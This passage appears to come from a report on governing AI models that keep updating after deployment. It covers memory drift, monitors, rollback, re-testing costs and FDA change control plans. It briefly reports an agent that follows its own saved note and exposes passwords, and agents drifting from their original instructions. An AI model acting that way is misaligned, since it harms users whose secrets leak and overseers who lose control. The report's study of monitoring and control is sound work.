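Delayed effects are harder to test for. In another of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, a developer asks an agent to write a script that checks whether services are working, and the agent saves a note on how to run it. Weeks later, the agent follows the note and exposes passwords. A test run when the agent saved the note would have found nothing wrong.

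The opposite view is that a developer can validate the updating process without testing every version it produces. Testing the anchor, the current version and a few extreme cases may be enough, provided that each update is small, the total change is capped and the developer can undo any step. With a million personal versions, the developer can test a random sample. If 300 versions all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all versions are faulty, because a 1% failure rate would produce no failures only 4.9% of the time. At $100 each, the tests would cost $30,000. Up to 10,000 people could still have a faulty version, and the developer would need permission to test on private memories.

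The strength of this argument depends on the three conditions. A small change to the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, as Kaplan's harmless medical training showed. That was a complete fine-tuning run, though, and nobody has published how much a single five-hour update can change behaviour. A developer can restore old weights within minutes or hours, but can't undo the leak of a password. Restoring the weights also doesn't remove notes that the faulty version saved in the memory kept for each user. The argument is therefore good for shared weights in a product where mistakes are easy to fix, and much weaker for agents that have their own memory and can act on live systems.

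### Limits, monitoring, rollback and full re-testing

A limit on how far updates can move the model should apply to the total change since the anchor, because many permitted updates can add up to a large change. For example, the developer could cap the share of prompts in a fixed set on which the model's answer differs from the anchor's. This check needs no grading, but it blocks improvements along with regressions, because a model that learns something useful has to change some of its answers.

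*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking an agent's memory against a trusted record of the facts. Software would convert both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure the distance between them. A growing distance would indicate *semantic drift*, for example when repeated summarising has distorted the facts. This would suit gradual distortion better than isolated errors, because changing one digit of a medicine's dose may hardly change the numbers. The paper also warns of *procedural drift*, in which an agent saves a clumsy workaround and keeps using it, and *goal drift*, in which it moves away from its original instructions. Comparing facts could miss both kinds of drift.

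It may be best to stop a bad memory before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the question and the retrieved notes and predicts whether they will lead to a violation. It caught 97.0% of violations on the medical records and 98.4% on a university's records. Judging from its published scores, roughly half of its warnings were false on the medical records and about 60% on the university's. If the model responds to a warning by answering without memory, a false warning only loses some convenience. Blocking the answer or sending it to a person would quickly become a burden. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls over what an agent may write to memory, how long it keeps each item, when it retrieves it and how people can delete it.

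Monitoring a deployed model finds problems that fixed test suites miss, as when Cursor discovered the falling edit rate. With Composer 2.5 in May 2026, Cursor reported, as OpenAI had, that benchmarks are weak at measuring conversational style, and it reported a similar weakness in measuring how much effort a model puts into a task. But monitoring adds little if it tracks the same signals that supply the reward, as with OpenAI's user ratings. Developers should also track measures outside the reward, such as how often someone later has to repair the code, and set alarm limits that account for frequent checks.

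Automatic rollback works well for an update that is suddenly and obviously worse. After gradual drift, the previous version is almost as bad as the current one, so the program has to restore the anchor or the last version that passed a full test. In the example above, that discards three days of training. The developer also has to find the cause before training resumes, since the same reward and users are likely to push the model the same way again.

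Periodic full re-testing makes up for the small size of the suite that runs on every update. At the report's example prices, running the $8,000 full suite on every update would cost about $14 million a year. Running it weekly would cost about $416,000, and running the $100 short suite on every update would add about $175,000. With weekly testing, up to a week of updates would be covered only by the short suite. The full suite also takes time to run, so a developer could pause updates until it finishes, or let them continue and compare later versions with the checkpoint being tested.

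### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators faced this problem before chatbot developers did, because a manufacturer that retrains its software on new patients' data would normally need permission for each significant change. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new application, provided the device remains safe and effective.

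The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain:

- **Description of modifications.** This lists each planned change, how often updates will happen, and whether they will go to every device or adapt to one hospital or patient. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.
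- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the pass criteria fixed beforehand.
- **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software twice a year on scans from new models of scanner, and require that the new version detect at least as many strokes as the old one. Using the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

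The protocol should compare each modified version with both the original device and the last modified version. Test data must stay separate from training data. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer has to record the result and leave the change out. The FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor devices after updates and to tell users what has changed.

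The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, which it also calls continuous learning, but notes that they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what these updates can change and discuss them with the agency first. A plan that adapts a device to individual hospitals or patients should explain which local conditions justify a change.

The guidance is nonbinding, but an approved plan has legal force. Significant changes that depart from the plan probably need a new application, and selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the manufacturer must make the changes exactly as the plan describes.

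Such a plan suits software with one narrow purpose better than it suits a chatbot or a coding agent. Reinforcement learning from live use strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, so a developer can't list the changes in advance. Cursor, for example, could not have listed "asks questions to avoid risky edits" among its planned modifications. A developer could instead describe the procedure, including its data sources, reward, step size, tests and maximum allowed decline from the anchor, but an approver would be accepting a method without knowing what it will produce. Developers of general models could still adopt the FDA's rules on comparing each version with the original and leaving out changes that fail now, because those rules don't depend on predicting the change.
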